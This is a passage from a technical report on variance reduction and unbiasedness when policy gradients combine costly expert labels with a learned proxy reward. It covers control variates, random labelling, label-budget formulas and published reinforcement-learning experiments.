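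Angelopoulos and colleagues trace the estimator of an average to survey sampling, where it is called the difference estimator, and note close relatives in the missing-data literature. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a language-model judge, the estimator is unbiased at any sample size. This matters here because many statistical guarantees hold only for large samples, and a training batch may contain only a handful of labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) applies the same correction to a loss computed from preference comparisons.

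### Computing the compensation term

The residual term needs labels. The compensation term needs only r̃ and the policy, and there are several ways to get it.

If the policy chooses from a short list, such as the options of a multiple-choice question, the developer can sum over the whole list:

Ĝ = Σ r̃(x, y) ∇θπθ(y|x).

For a given prompt this is exact, but for free text the sum is infeasible to compute, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens.

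A sum over the next token is feasible, however. Pan, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *ABC*, build their estimator on this. Write hₜ for the prompt plus the tokens before position t. They train a second network, a critic, to predict V̂(hₜ), the average reward from that point on, and Â(hₜ, w), the amount by which choosing token w raises or lowers that average. The critic's outputs Â are centred, so that their average over the policy's next-token probabilities is zero. For the token yₜ, the gradient estimate is

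(r − V̂(hₜ) − Σₖ Â(hₖ, yₖ)) ∇θ log πθ(yₜ|hₜ) + Σw Â(hₜ, w) ∇θπθ(w|hₜ),

where k runs from t to the end of the answer and w over the vocabulary. The full estimate adds these up over all the tokens.

V̂ plus the sum of the Â's predicts the answer's reward, so the expression has the familiar form of a residual times a score, plus compensation. Only the current token needs compensating, because its score is fixed before the policy picks any later token, and a later token's centred Â averages to zero whatever that score is. The estimator is therefore unbiased for any centred Â, and if the critic's predictions are exact, the residual is zero. However, the critic must give a value for every possible next token, which an ordinary reward model that scores finished answers doesn't do.

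Pan and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems, using language models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a critic with 8 billion. After 100 updates on a total of about 0.8 million answers, it was competitive with a variant of GRPO that needed substantially more updates. But they had first trained the critic on about 8.2 million answers with known rewards. Those answers were easy to check automatically, so the result concerns saving updates rather than expert labels.

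For a reward model that scores whole answers, the obvious route is more sampling. The policy writes N answers, with N much larger than n, and the proxy scores them all:

Ĝ = (1/N) Σ r̃ s.

The proxy term is the biased estimator from the previous section, but here the residual term cancels its bias. The N answers may include the labelled ones but must also include others. If both terms use exactly the same answers and c = 1, then (r − r̃) s + r̃ s = r s for each answer, and the proxy has no effect.

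*A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (Liu, Neary and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to simulated robots. An accurate but compute-intensive simulator corresponds to the expert, and a crude one to the proxy. Each update runs a few episodes in both simulators and many more in the crude one alone. Because the two simulators produce different episodes, Liu and colleagues make the paired runs more alike by reusing the starting state and the random numbers that select the actions. With a learned reward model, the pairing is automatic because r and r̃ rate the same answer.

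In one test, the crude simulator's reward was the negative of the true reward, and the method could still help. This follows from the algebra, because a reliably wrong proxy is as informative as a reliably right one, and a negative c lets the method use that information.

### Differentiating through the proxy

When the action is continuous, such as the force on a robot's joint, we can compute the compensation term with less noise by writing the action as a differentiable function of the policy parameter θ and separate noise, which is called reparameterisation. Suppose the policy outputs a = θ + ε, where ε is standard normal noise, so the score s is ε. If the proxy is r̃(a) = 2a, its average is 2θ and the gradient of that average is 2. At θ = 0, the sampled estimate r̃ s is 2ε², which averages 2 but has a variance of 8. With reparameterisation, we hold ε fixed and differentiate 2(θ + ε) with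 respect to θ, which gives 2 every time.

We can differentiate the proxy because it is a neural network, but we usually can't differentiate the true reward, because an expert's verdict or a physical experiment has no formula. If the true reward in this example is −(a − 3)², the true gradient at θ = 0 is 6. The residual term contributes 4 of this on average, and the derivative of the proxy contributes the other 2.

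In *Q-Prop*, Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues (2016) used this for simulated robots. Their proxy is a critic that predicts the total future reward after an action, which they replace with its linear approximation around the policy's mean action μ. The average of a linear function depends only on μ, so the compensation term at each state is the critic's slope at μ times the gradient of μ with respect to θ, and they can compute it without sampling actions. A weight that can vary with the state plays the role of c. Their preferred variant turns the correction off where the critic seems to be negatively correlated with the observed rewards.

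On a simulated running task, that variant reached an average reward of 4,000 with about a tenth of the samples needed by TRPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. The comparison with DDPG is more relevant here, because DDPG follows the critic's gradient with no residual term. On the running task, DDPG passed the target score after 600 episodes, while Q-Prop took 20,785. On a harder task with a humanoid body, Q-Prop passed the target of 2,500 after 14,750 episodes, while DDPG never scored above 552. The algorithms differ in other ways too, so the missing correction may not explain all of this, but the results are consistent with an uncorrected proxy being fast when its gradients are good and unreliable otherwise.

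Grathwohl, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Backpropagation through the Void*, dropped the linear approximation. Their LAX estimator is

(r(a) − r̃(a)) s + ∇θ r̃(a(θ, ε)),

and it is unbiased for any differentiable r̃. They also train r̃ differently. Gu and colleagues fit the critic to rewards by reducing its squared error, but in LAX the surrogate learns to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate directly. This turns out to be easy. The variance is the average squared estimate minus the square of its mean, and the mean doesn't depend on r̃'s parameters. The derivative of the squared estimate with respect to those parameters is therefore an unbiased guide to lowering the variance.

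For discrete actions they introduce a second estimator, RELAX. It adds random noise to the log-probability of each option and picks the option y with the highest total, with the noise distributed so that each option wins with exactly its probability under the policy. The list of totals, z, is continuous and can be differentiated. Let z̃ be another draw of the totals, conditional on the same option winning. RELAX is

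(r(y) − r̃(z̃)) ∇θ log πθ(y) + ∇θ r̃(z) − ∇θ r̃(z̃).

On average, the two terms containing z̃ add up to −∇θE[r̃(z)] and the term ∇θ r̃(z) cancels them, so the proxy reward adds no bias. On two simple control tasks with discrete actions, RELAX needed fewer than half as many episodes as a standard method with a learned baseline (472 against 1,152 for balancing a pole on a cart).

This approach is hard to apply to text. A tiny change in θ usually leaves a sampled token unchanged and occasionally replaces it with a different one, so the reward of the sampled text has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. RELAX avoids this problem, but only with a surrogate that accepts the totals z as input. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token becomes a list of 50,000 numbers. Such input is unlike the real text a reward model is trained on, so the model's output could be anything. The estimate would remain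 unbiased but might be very noisy. Each token also depends on the tokens before it, so relaxing a whole answer means carrying derivatives through the entire generation.

Grathwohl and colleagues avoid that last problem in their reinforcement-learning version by relaxing one action at a time and leaving the rest of the episode unchanged. A developer could do the same with tokens. But a critic that can score single tokens can usually score the whole vocabulary in one pass, and summing over it exactly is then simpler. For reward models that score only finished answers, extra sampling seems more practical.

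### Labelling answers at random

It is often convenient to decide answer by answer whether to pay for a label. Let z now be 1 if the expert labels an answer and 0 if not, and let p be the probability that z = 1. The developer sets p, so it is known, and it may depend on the prompt, the answer and the proxy's prediction. With c = 1, each answer contributes

[r̃ + (z/p)(r − r̃)] s

to the gradient estimate, which is the average of these contributions over the whole batch. An unlabelled answer contributes its proxy reward times its score. A labelled one also contributes its residual, multiplied by 1/p so that it stands in for similar answers that went unlabelled.

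To see that this is unbiased, fix a prompt and an answer. The average of z is p, and the draw that decides on labelling has nothing to do with the rating the expert would give. So

E[(z/p)(r − r̃) | x, y] = (p/p)(r − r̃) = r − r̃.

The bracket's average is therefore r̃ + r − r̃ = r for every answer. Multiplying by s and averaging over the policy's answers gives E[r s] = ∇θJ. If the expert's ratings are noisy, the same argument works with r as the average rating.

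The table shows the two-answer example with p = 0.1.

| Answer | Labelled? | Probability | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | no | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| A | yes | 0.05 | 2.30 |
| B | no | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| B | yes | 0.05 | 4.05 |

The unlabelled answers average −0.075, which has the wrong sign, and the labelled ones average 3.175. Weighting these averages by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.25. Most of the signal comes from rare, large corrections, so a small p can make the estimate noisy. The next section covers the best choice of p.

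The division by p fails if p is zero. Suppose the developer never sends B to the expert, perhaps because the proxy scores it with high confidence. A still averages 0.5, but B now contributes −0.45 every time, and the mean drops to 0.025. Labeling A more often would not reveal the proxy's error on B. So p must be positive for every answer the policy might give, unless the developer knows in advance that the residual for that answer is zero.

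*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses this kind of labelling. An automatic verifier rates every answer, and an audit checks each accepted answer with probability 1, 0.5 or 0.25. Dividing each audit result by that probability gives an unbiased estimate, at a fixed policy, of how the rate of wrongly accepted answers changes with θ. Subtracting this from the gradient of the acceptance rate estimates the gradient of the rate at which answers are both accepted and correct. Rejected answers are never audited, so this gradient equals the true gradient only if the verifier doesn't reject correct answers. In training, the paper also rescales the correction, so the final update is not unbiased, even though the estimates behind it are.

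When p is the same for every answer, the random form differs from the residual-corrected estimator with sampled compensation only in dividing the residuals by the expected number of labels, pN, instead of the actual number, n. Dividing by n is also unbiased as long as the batch contains at least one label, because the labelled answers are still a fair sample. For a general weight c, the bracket becomes c r̃ + (z/p)(r − c r̃), and the proof doesn't change.

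### What the proof requires

The answers must come from the current policy, and the scores must be computed at that policy's θ. Otherwise E[r̃ s] = ∇θE[r̃] and its counterpart for r do not hold. Many algorithms take several optimiser steps on one batch, but only the first step meets this condition exactly, so Pan and colleagues take one step per batch. A later section covers answers from another policy.

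The developer must also finalize r̃ before using any of the batch's labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues likewise assume a predictor that is independent of the data. A proxy that has already trained on a label tends to match it, so its residuals are smaller on labelled answers than on the others, and the correction is too weak. LAX and ABC compute the gradient from a batch before training the surrogate on it. Q-Prop's published algorithm trains the critic first, on a pool of data that already includes the current batch.

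The same rule applies to the weight c. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for a fixed weight and note that the result extends to any weight independent of the true labels. Liu and colleagues set c from running averages that include the current batch, which is convenient but departs slightly from the theory. Using only earlier batches would satisfy the independence condition.

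Finally, the same r̃ must appear in the residual and the compensation term, or the two gradients no longer cancel. This condition is easy to break by accident, for instance by clipping extreme proxy rewards in only one term or by using a smaller, faster reward model for the extra answers. The proxy can be a judge that samples its verdicts, provided it works the same way in both terms, because the proof depends only on its average verdict.

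The developer can still retrain the proxy between steps. The proof applies at each step because r̃ is a fixed function when the step begins, however it was trained. Each estimate is therefore unbiased for the true gradient at that step's policy, as the usual convergence guarantees require. Liu and colleagues prove that REINFORCE with their estimator drives the average size of the true gradient to zero, under standard assumptions such as bounded rewards and suitably shrinking step sizes.

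Retraining can still bias the estimate. If r̃ learns from the policy's answers, its parameters depend indirectly on θ, and if it shares layers with the policy, it depends on θ directly. Automatic differentiation may then add a term E[∇θ r̃], the change in the proxy's own ratings, which the residual term doesn't cancel. Suppose that in the two-answer example the proxy's rating of A is 0.6 + θ. At θ = 0 the ratings are the same as before, but differentiating E[r̃] in full gives −0.075 + 0.5 = 0.425, and the corrected estimate becomes 0.75 instead of 0.25. The "stop-gradient" or "detach" operation in training software prevents this by treating r̃ as a constant. With LAX and Q-Prop, the derivative should pass through the action that r̃ receives as input, but not through r̃'s parameters.

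### One training step

The following procedure uses random labelling and a reward model that scores whole answers.

1. Freeze the policy πθ and the proxy r̃. Choose c, the rule for p and the baseline b(x) without using any label from the coming batch.
2. Draw N prompts and sample one answer to each from πθ.
3. Compute r̃ for all N answers.
4. For each answer, draw z = 1 with probability p, and otherwise set z = 0. Send the answers with z = 1 to the expert and record r.
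5. Compute the corrected reward R = c r̃ + (z/p)(r − c r̃). For an unlabelled answer this is just c r̃.
6. Compute ĝ as the average of (R − b(x)) s over all N answers, treating R and b as constants.
7. Take one optimiser step along ĝ.
8. Add the new labels to the proxy's training data, retrain r̃ if there are enough of them, and go back to line 1 with fresh answers.

Since R is a single number per answer, any REINFORCE implementation works without changes if it accepts R in place of the reward and doesn't rescale R in a way that depends on the batch.

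If the objective includes a KL penalty with weight β, the developer also subtracts β log(πθ(y|x)/πref(y|x)) from R for every answer, labelled or not. The penalty needs neither a label nor a proxy, because both probabilities are available for any sampled answer. Unlike the reward, the penalty depends directly on θ. Grathwohl and colleagues give a general rule for this case, which is to add the direct derivative to the estimate. Here that derivative is −βs, which averages to zero, so the developer can leave it out.

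## How many true-reward labels the proxy saves

The residual-corrected estimator is unbiased no matter how bad the proxy is, so the proxy is worth including only if it lowers the variance. The largest possible reduction depends on a single correlation, and we can express the reduction as a number of true-reward labels saved.

### The variance and the best coefficient

Suppose the expert labels n answers and the proxy scores N separate ones, all from the current policy. The estimator is

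ĝ = (1/n) Σ (r − c r̃) s + (c/N) Σ r̃ s,

where the first sum runs over the labelled answers and the second over the others. The two sums use independent answers, so their variances add. Because gradients are vectors, Cov here means the average dot product of two quantities' deviations from their means. Expanding the square gives

Var(ĝ) = (1/n) [Var(rs) − 2c Cov(rs, r̃s) + c² (1 + n/N) Var(r̃s)].

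The n/N comes from estimating the compensation term by sampling, and it vanishes if that term is exact. The expression is a parabola in c with its lowest point at

c* = Cov(rs, r̃s) / [Var(r̃s)(1 + n/N)].

Labels alone would give a variance of Var(rs)/n. At c*, the variance is that amount multiplied by

1 − ρ² N/(n + N),

where ρ = Cov(rs, r̃s)/√(Var(rs) Var(r̃s)). Chen and colleagues derive a coefficient of the same form for estimating an average from yes-or-no labels.

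With 100 labels and 900 proxy scores, N/(n + N) is 0.9. If ρ = 0.8, the factor is 1 − 0.64 × 0.9 = 0.424, so the 100 labels are equivalent to 100/0.424, or about 236, labels without the proxy. If ρ = 0.5, the factor is 0.775 and they are equivalent to about 129. The table's values for c assume that rs and r̃s have equal variances.

| ρ | Best c | Variance factor | Worth in labels | Worth with unlimited N | Factor at c = 1 |
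| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.964 | 104 | 104 | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.775 | 129 | 133 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.424 | 236 | 278 | 0.51 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.188 | 533 | 1,026 | 0.21 |

More proxy scores help only up to a ceiling of n/(1 − ρ²) labels. We can see why by rewriting the smallest variance as

Var(rs) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/(n + N)].

The proxy accounts for a share ρ² of the noise. That share averages out over all n + N answers, while the rest averages out over only the labelled ones. At ρ = 0.5, going from 900 proxy scores to infinitely many is worth four more labels.

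An experiment on search results shows the ceiling in practice. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimated how many of a search engine's top four results were relevant, using 30 queries labelled by humans and 60,000 judged by a language model. Adding the model's judgements cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human labels would give on their own. Using only 3,000 judged queries, or 100 per human label, gave nearly the same standard error. Those 3,000 judgements would cost about $47, compared with $946 for all 60,000.

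### Getting c wrong

The last column of the table shows the risk of setting c = 1. With equal variances and 900 proxy scores, this makes the estimate noisier than using labels alone whenever ρ is below about 0.56. The risk also depends on the proxy's scale. If ρ = 0.8 but the proxy's contributions have twice the standard deviation of the true ones, c = 1 multiplies the labels-only variance by 2.24, while the best coefficient, 0.36, multiplies it by 0.424.

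Moderate errors in c only slightly weaken the variance reduction. If c differs from c* by a fraction δ, the reduction is multiplied by 1 − δ², so a coefficient that is 50% too large or too small keeps three quarters of it. The proxy increases the variance only if c has the wrong sign or is more than twice c*. A developer with only a rough estimate of c from earlier batches should therefore err towards zero.

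Averaging the proxy term over all n + N answers, including the labelled ones, is often simpler. This gives the same family of estimators with c rescaled, so the smallest variance is unchanged and the best coefficient becomes Cov(rs, r̃s)/Var(r̃s).

A single multiplier can't correct a proxy whose relationship to the true reward is curved, such as one that distinguishes well among bad answers but gives all good answers nearly the same score. Chen and colleagues show that, for estimating an average, the best use of a judge's score is to replace it with the expected human label given that score. A multiplier achieves this for yes-or-no scores, but not in general. A developer could fit a curve from r̃ to r on old labels and use the fitted values as the proxy.

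### What ρ correlates

ρ is the correlation between the gradient contributions rs and r̃s, which can be very different from the correlation between the rewards. In the two-answer example the proxy ranks the answers in the wrong order, so the rewards have a correlation of −1. The gradient contributions of A and B are 0.5 and 0 for the true reward, and 0.3 and −0.45 for the proxy. Both are higher for A, so ρ = +1.

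This happens because the score changes sign between A and B, and both rewards are positive on average. Each average reward, multiplied by the score, adds noise to its own gradient estimate, and the two noise terms are positively correlated. A baseline removes this noise without any extra proxy evaluations, so to find out what the proxy adds, a developer should subtract a baseline from each reward before measuring ρ.

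Let b and b̃ be the average true and proxy rewards on a prompt. The noise in a single answer's gradient is usually much larger than the average gradient, and if we neglect the latter,

ρ ≈ E[(r − b)(r̃ − b̃)‖s‖²] / √(E[(r − b)²‖s‖²] E[(r̃ − b̃)²‖s‖²]).

This is the correlation between the two rewards among answers to the same prompt, with each answer weighted by the squared length of its score. It also makes ρ convenient to estimate from a pilot batch, because the developer can store the single number ‖s‖² for each labelled answer instead of its gradient.

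ρ is a total over all parameters. With one c for the whole gradient, the variance can rise in some directions while the total falls. A separate coefficient for each group of parameters or type of prompt could do better, but the developer would have to estimate more coefficients from the same few labels.

### Evidence from evaluation

The best measurements of how many labels a proxy saves come from evaluation, where the aim is to estimate an average score. In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) estimated how often people prefer one language model's answers to another's. They used human labels for a random subset of the comparisons, had a reward model or GPT-4 judge all of them, and combined the two with a control variate. When judge scores are plentiful, this saves a fraction ρ² of the human labels, where ρ is now the correlation between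 the human and synthetic verdicts themselves. They averaged this fraction over pairs of models with at least 100 human labels.

| Judge | Chatbot Arena | MT Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GRM, 2 billion | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |

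Without fine-tuning, the judges saved at most 12.2% of the labels. The fine-tuned versions learned from human comparisons on the same benchmark, excluding those that involved the model under evaluation. Labels from earlier versions of the policy give a developer similar data during training.

Zhou and colleagues checked the prediction by drawing repeated subsamples of the labels, and the measured errors matched it almost exactly. They estimated the coefficient from the same labels they used for the correction, which biases the result, but the bias was negligible in their data. It might matter more in policy training, where a batch may have only a few labels and the bias could recur at every step.

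A saving of 24.8% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, and 12.2% to about 0.35. So ρ = 0.5 in the earlier table roughly matches the best of these results, and ρ = 0.8 would need a much better proxy or a less noisy true reward. Zhou and colleagues' human labels are individual votes, and no judge can predict the part of a vote that depends on who cast it. When they treated GPT-4's verdicts as the truth instead, the untuned GRM model saved 22.8% of the labels on Chatbot Arena, compared with 10.6% when the labels came from humans. An expert who spends an hour on each answer may also give more consistent labels than a casual voter.

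### Why the savings may not carry over to gradients

Suppose the true reward has a variance of 3 between prompts, because some questions are harder than others, and a variance of 1 among answers to the same prompt. A proxy with the same variances matches the differences between prompts perfectly, but its correlation with the true reward within a prompt is only 0.2. The overall correlation is then (3 + 0.2)/4 = 0.8, and the proxy saves up to 64% of the labels needed to estimate the average reward. In the gradient, a good baseline has already removed the differences between prompts, so if the length of the score is unrelated to the rewards, ρ is 0.2 and the proxy saves at most 4%.

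A proxy can also be nearly useless for estimating an average but valuable for the gradient. If its correlation with the true reward is 0.8 within each prompt, but its level varies between prompts with a variance of 3 for reasons unrelated to the true reward, the overall correlation is only 0.8/4 = 0.2. Reward models trained on comparisons may be closer to this case, since their training doesn't determine the proxy's level for each prompt.

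Differences between prompts affect Zhou and colleagues' win rates less, because each comparison involves two answers to the same prompt. But those answers come from two different models, and a single policy's answers to a prompt may be more alike, which would make them harder for a proxy to rank correctly. The gradient also gives more weight to answers with long score vectors, and a proxy with a good average correlation may do poorly on those answers. A developer therefore has to measure ρ on the policy's own gradient contributions, and measure it again as the policy changes.

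### Splitting a budget

Let M = n + N be the total number of answers. Each answer costs G, which covers generating it, scoring it with the proxy and computing its gradient, and each label costs a further L. The developer wants to minimise

(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/M, subject to nL + MG = B,

where B is the budget. At the best split, another dollar reduces the variance equally whether it goes on labels or on answers. Setting the two reductions equal gives

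n/M = √[(1 − ρ²)G / (ρ²L)].

If the right-hand side is above 1, the developer should label every answer.

If a label costs $100, an answer costs 10 cents and ρ = 0.8, the best plan is to label about one answer in 42. A budget of $10,000 then pays for 96 labels among 4,000 answers, which give an estimate as precise as about 256 labels would without the proxy. Spending the whole budget on labels would buy 100. At ρ = 0.5, the best plan is to label about one answer in 18, and the same budget gives the precision of about 129 labels.

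If we neglect the cost of generating answers when the developer buys only labels, the best split multiplies the variance by

(√(1 − ρ²) + |ρ|√(G/L))².

This exceeds 1 when the proxy is too expensive. With ρ = 0.8, the proxy helps only if a proxy score costs less than 25% as much as a label. The limit falls to about 7% at ρ = 0.5 and 1% at ρ = 0.2. A small reward model easily meets these limits when each label takes an hour of an expert's time. A large language model that reasons at length before scoring may cost too much if the labels are quick human votes.

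In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) derive a similar rule for estimating an average with c = 1. The best labelling rate is √(k·MSE / (V − MSE)), where k is the price ratio, MSE is the proxy's mean squared error and V is the true reward's variance. When the MSE is nearly as large as V, or larger, the rule is to label everything.

### Choosing which answers to label

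A developer can do better than a constant rate by labelling the answers on which the proxy is least reliable. In the random-labelling scheme, an answer contributes [r̃ + (z/p)(r − r̃)]s to the gradient. For a fixed prompt and answer, only the labelling indicator z is random, and z/p has variance (1 − p)/p. The variance per answer is therefore

Var(rs) + E[((1 − p)/p)(r − r̃)²‖s‖²].

The first term is the value under full labelling, and the second is the amount added by leaving some answers unlabelled. In the two-answer example with p = 0.1, the first term is 0.0625 and the second is 9 × 0.121 = 1.09. The proxy's errors in this example are so large that applying Angelopoulos and colleagues' rule to the gradient would mean labelling every answer.

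Suppose the developer can afford to label a given fraction of answers on average. Changing p affects only E[(r − r̃)²‖s‖²/p], and a Lagrange multiplier gives the solution

p ∝ ‖s‖ √(E[(r − r̃)² | x, y]),

with a maximum of 1. The labelling probability should be proportional to the expected size of the residual times the score. For estimating an average, Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the same rule without ‖s‖. The score matters for the gradient because an error on an answer that hardly moves the parameters does little damage. A developer can compute ‖s‖ before buying a label, though it requires a separate gradient for each answer, and ordinary training code only computes the sum over a batch.

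Suppose the residual times the score has a typical size of 1 on a tenth of the answers and 0.1 on the rest, and the developer can label 10% of all answers. With a constant labeling rate, the extra variance is 9 × 0.109 = 0.98. Under the best rule, the developer labels 53% of the first group and 5.3% of the rest, which reduces the extra variance to 0.25 for the same number of labels.

The developer has to predict the size of the residual without seeing r. Angelopoulos and colleagues report practical difficulties, including a lack of labels at the start and automatic raters whose stated uncertainty is unreliable. Overconfidence is dangerous because if the proxy is badly wrong about an answer but p is 0.001, the error usually goes unnoticed, and when a label does reveal it, the correction is multiplied by 1,000. The estimate is still unbiased, but its variance can be enormous. Setting a minimum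 value for p limits the variance and uses only a few labels.

The extra variance also depends on the proxy's overall level. If r̃ is 10 points too high on every answer to a prompt, its own expected gradient doesn't change, but every residual is off by 10 points and the extra variance grows. Subtracting a baseline from the final corrected reward doesn't help, because the random factor z/p has already multiplied the residual. The developer should first use earlier labels to shift r̃ to the expert's scale.

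### Two simulators for one robot

Liu and colleagues, whose method pairs an accurate simulator with a crude one, ran the most thorough training experiments with this kind of estimator. They used three standard simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah). The unmodified simulator served as the crude one. In the accurate simulator, which defined the true objective, they multiplied gravity or friction by 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 2 or 5. Each update used 100 samples from the accurate simulator and up to 100 times as many from the crude one. They repeated each of the 15 settings with 20 random seeds and compared the results with REINFORCE with a learned baseline, trained only on accurate samples.

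On Hopper and Walker2d, the combined estimator significantly improved the average final return in all eight settings where the multiplier was between 0.5 and 2. On HalfCheetah it made little difference in that range, while training on the crude simulator alone significantly hurt performance. When Liu and colleagues varied the gravity on Hopper, the gain rose and fell with the correlation between the simulators. It was largest at a multiplier of 0.8, smaller at 2, and absent at 5, where the correlation was close to zero.

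Two competing methods that train on the crude data more directly sometimes scored higher than the combined estimator, but one of them collapsed more often. Liu and colleagues counted a collapse whenever a method's median final return was less than half that of REINFORCE on accurate samples alone. Over the 15 settings, the combined estimator and one competitor each collapsed once, while the other competitor and training on the crude simulator alone each collapsed five times. The combined estimator collapsed on HalfCheetah with five times the friction, and Liu and colleagues suspect that noise in their estimate of c was the cause.

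Reducing variance doesn't speed up learning proportionally. The convergence bound on the remaining gradient has one term that depends on the gap between the initial policy and the best one, and a noise term multiplied by 1 − ρ². A better proxy reduces only the noise term. In a Hopper test, gains were large with 100 or 200 accurate samples per update but mostly disappeared above 500, presumably because noise was no longer the main obstacle.

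Liu and colleagues' ρ isn't quite the one in the formula above, because they compute the correlation and c from a single number per episode, based on rewards times log-probabilities before differentiation. The c that minimises this number's variance may not minimise the gradient's. In the two-answer example, both log-probabilities are −0.693, so their method would set c to −3.33, the slope of r against r̃. With an exact compensation term, that c raises the gradient's variance from 0.0625 to 2.25, while c = 2/3 reduces it to zero. Subtracting each reward's average first removes this problem in the example, and Liu and colleagues use a learned baseline in their main experiments.

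A learned reward model could be a better or worse proxy than a simulator with slightly wrong gravity. It rates the same answers that the expert labels, which should strengthen its correlation with the true reward. But it may lose accuracy as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data, a problem the simulator doesn't have because it isn't trained on data.

### ABC

Pan and colleagues measured gradient variance in language models using ABC, their method that sums over the next token. They computed a separate gradient for each of 4,096 answers before the first update and added up the variances over all parameters. A learned value baseline cut the variance of REINFORCE by about 30%. Adding the critic's token-by-token predictions cut it further for the models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, but not for the one with 1.7 billion, where the critic made a few extreme errors. Pan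 and colleagues prove that if the critic's reward prediction is never off by more than ε, the excess variance per token is at most ε² times the Fisher information matrix. This bound depends on the largest error, so a few bad predictions can make it large.

The table shows the average percentage of math problems in MATH500 answered correctly after training. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

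| Policy size | REINFORCE | Dr. GRPO | ABC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 29.5 | 47.4 | 53.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 62.3 | 67.1 | 68.8 |
| 4 billion | 75.5 | 80.3 | 78.5 |

Dr. GRPO took about 6,000 gradient steps and 1.6 million answers to reach these scores, about twice as many answers as ABC used. However, the largest model solved a smaller share of problems within 32 attempts with ABC than with Dr. GRPO on all four test sets.

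Because the true reward was available for every answer, the critic reduced only the noise from the policy's random choice of tokens. If the true reward came from a costly expert, the residual term would cover only a few answers, and the critic would have to predict rewards accurately after training on far fewer scored answers than it had here. The experiment still shows that a learned predictor can lower gradient variance in a language model more than a baseline does.

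### The missing experiment

A direct test would train a language model with a reward model scoring every answer and an expert labelling a random few. It would compare the corrected gradient with one estimated from expert labels alone at the same cost. Non-exhaustive searches of arXiv found no such experiment, so for language-model training, the label counts in this section are predictions from the variance formula.

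The closest experiments change the estimator. Cai and colleagues correct a verifier's rewards using its estimated error rates, but their update also averages each answer's score over its tokens, so it differs from the plain policy gradient even before any clipping. The random audits in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* are closer, but that method rescales the correction during training. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) studies which labels to acquire when training language models with GRPO, so its update isn't the plain policy gradient either.

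## Uses of the proxy that make the estimator biased

The residual-corrected estimator subtracts a multiple of r̃ s from the labelled answers and adds back an estimate of that term's mean. Several other ways of using a proxy change the mean of the gradient estimate, even though they look just as reasonable. In most of them, a larger batch doesn't remove the bias, and in the first described below, a better proxy can make the estimate worse.

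### The missing compensation term

Baselines are harmless, so a developer might subtract the proxy's prediction for the sampled answer and train on (r − r̃)s alone. The mean of that estimate is

E[(r − r̃) s] = ∇θJ − ∇θE[r̃] = −E[e s].

The policy is now trained to increase the average of r − r̃, so it moves towards answers that the proxy underrates, whether or not they are good. The table shows the two-answer example, where the true gradient is 0.25.

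| r̃(A), r̃(B) | Kind of proxy | Gradient without compensation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6, 0.9 | wrong order | 0.325 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | same score for both | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0 | half of r | 0.125 |
| 1, 0 | perfect | 0 |
| 1.5, 0 | 1.5 times r | −0.125 |

A perfect proxy leaves the policy nothing to learn from, and one that exaggerates the true differences makes the policy worse. A proxy that ranks the answers wrongly gives a slightly long step in the right direction. The mistake is therefore hard to notice, because training can appear to work while the proxy is poor, then stall or make the policy worse as the proxy improves.

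Instead of adding ∇θE[r̃] back, we can remove the bias by taking the prediction from a different answer. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* does this with a small model that predicts the average reward from the policy's internal activations. Some of those activations come from writing the answer, so a baseline computed from them would bias that answer's own gradient. The method therefore samples two answers to each prompt and gives each one the baseline predicted from the other. If we swap predictions this way in the two-answer example, even the proxy in the last row gives an average of 0.25, because the second answer carries no information about the first answer's score. However, swapping discards the proxy's information about differences between answers, which only a compensated term can use.

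### Where Q-Prop's gains came from

Q-Prop, the robot-control method that learned much faster than TRPO in its published tests, has a compensation term. But Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, read the code released with it and found that the code treats the two terms differently. It divides the residuals by their standard deviation in the batch, σ̂, and leaves the compensation term alone. In this report's notation the estimate is

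(1/σ̂)(r − r̃ − μ̂) s + ∇θE[r̃],

where μ̂ is the average residual. If we treat σ̂ as a constant and multiply through by it, the mean becomes ∇θJ + (σ̂ − 1)∇θE[r̃]. So the update follows the true gradient plus σ̂ − 1 times the proxy gradient, and the size of that extra part depends on the units of the reward.

In the two-answer example, the residuals of +0.4 and −0.9 have a standard deviation of 0.65. The first term averages 0.325/0.65 = 0.5, and the total is 0.5 − 0.075 = 0.425, which has the right sign. If the expert and the proxy both score out of 100 instead of 1, the first term is still 0.5, but the compensation term is −7.5, so the total is −7, which has the wrong sign. Dividing the compensation term by σ̂ as well would give a total of 0.385 on either scale.

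Tucker and colleagues ran the released code, a corrected version that divides both terms, and TRPO, with ten random seeds each. On the simulated runner and the humanoid, the corrected version did about as well as TRPO, and the released code did better than both. On a simple pole-balancing task, all three performed almost the same. So the gains seem to have come from relying on the critic, which introduced some bias, rather than from the unbiased variance reduction that the theory describes.

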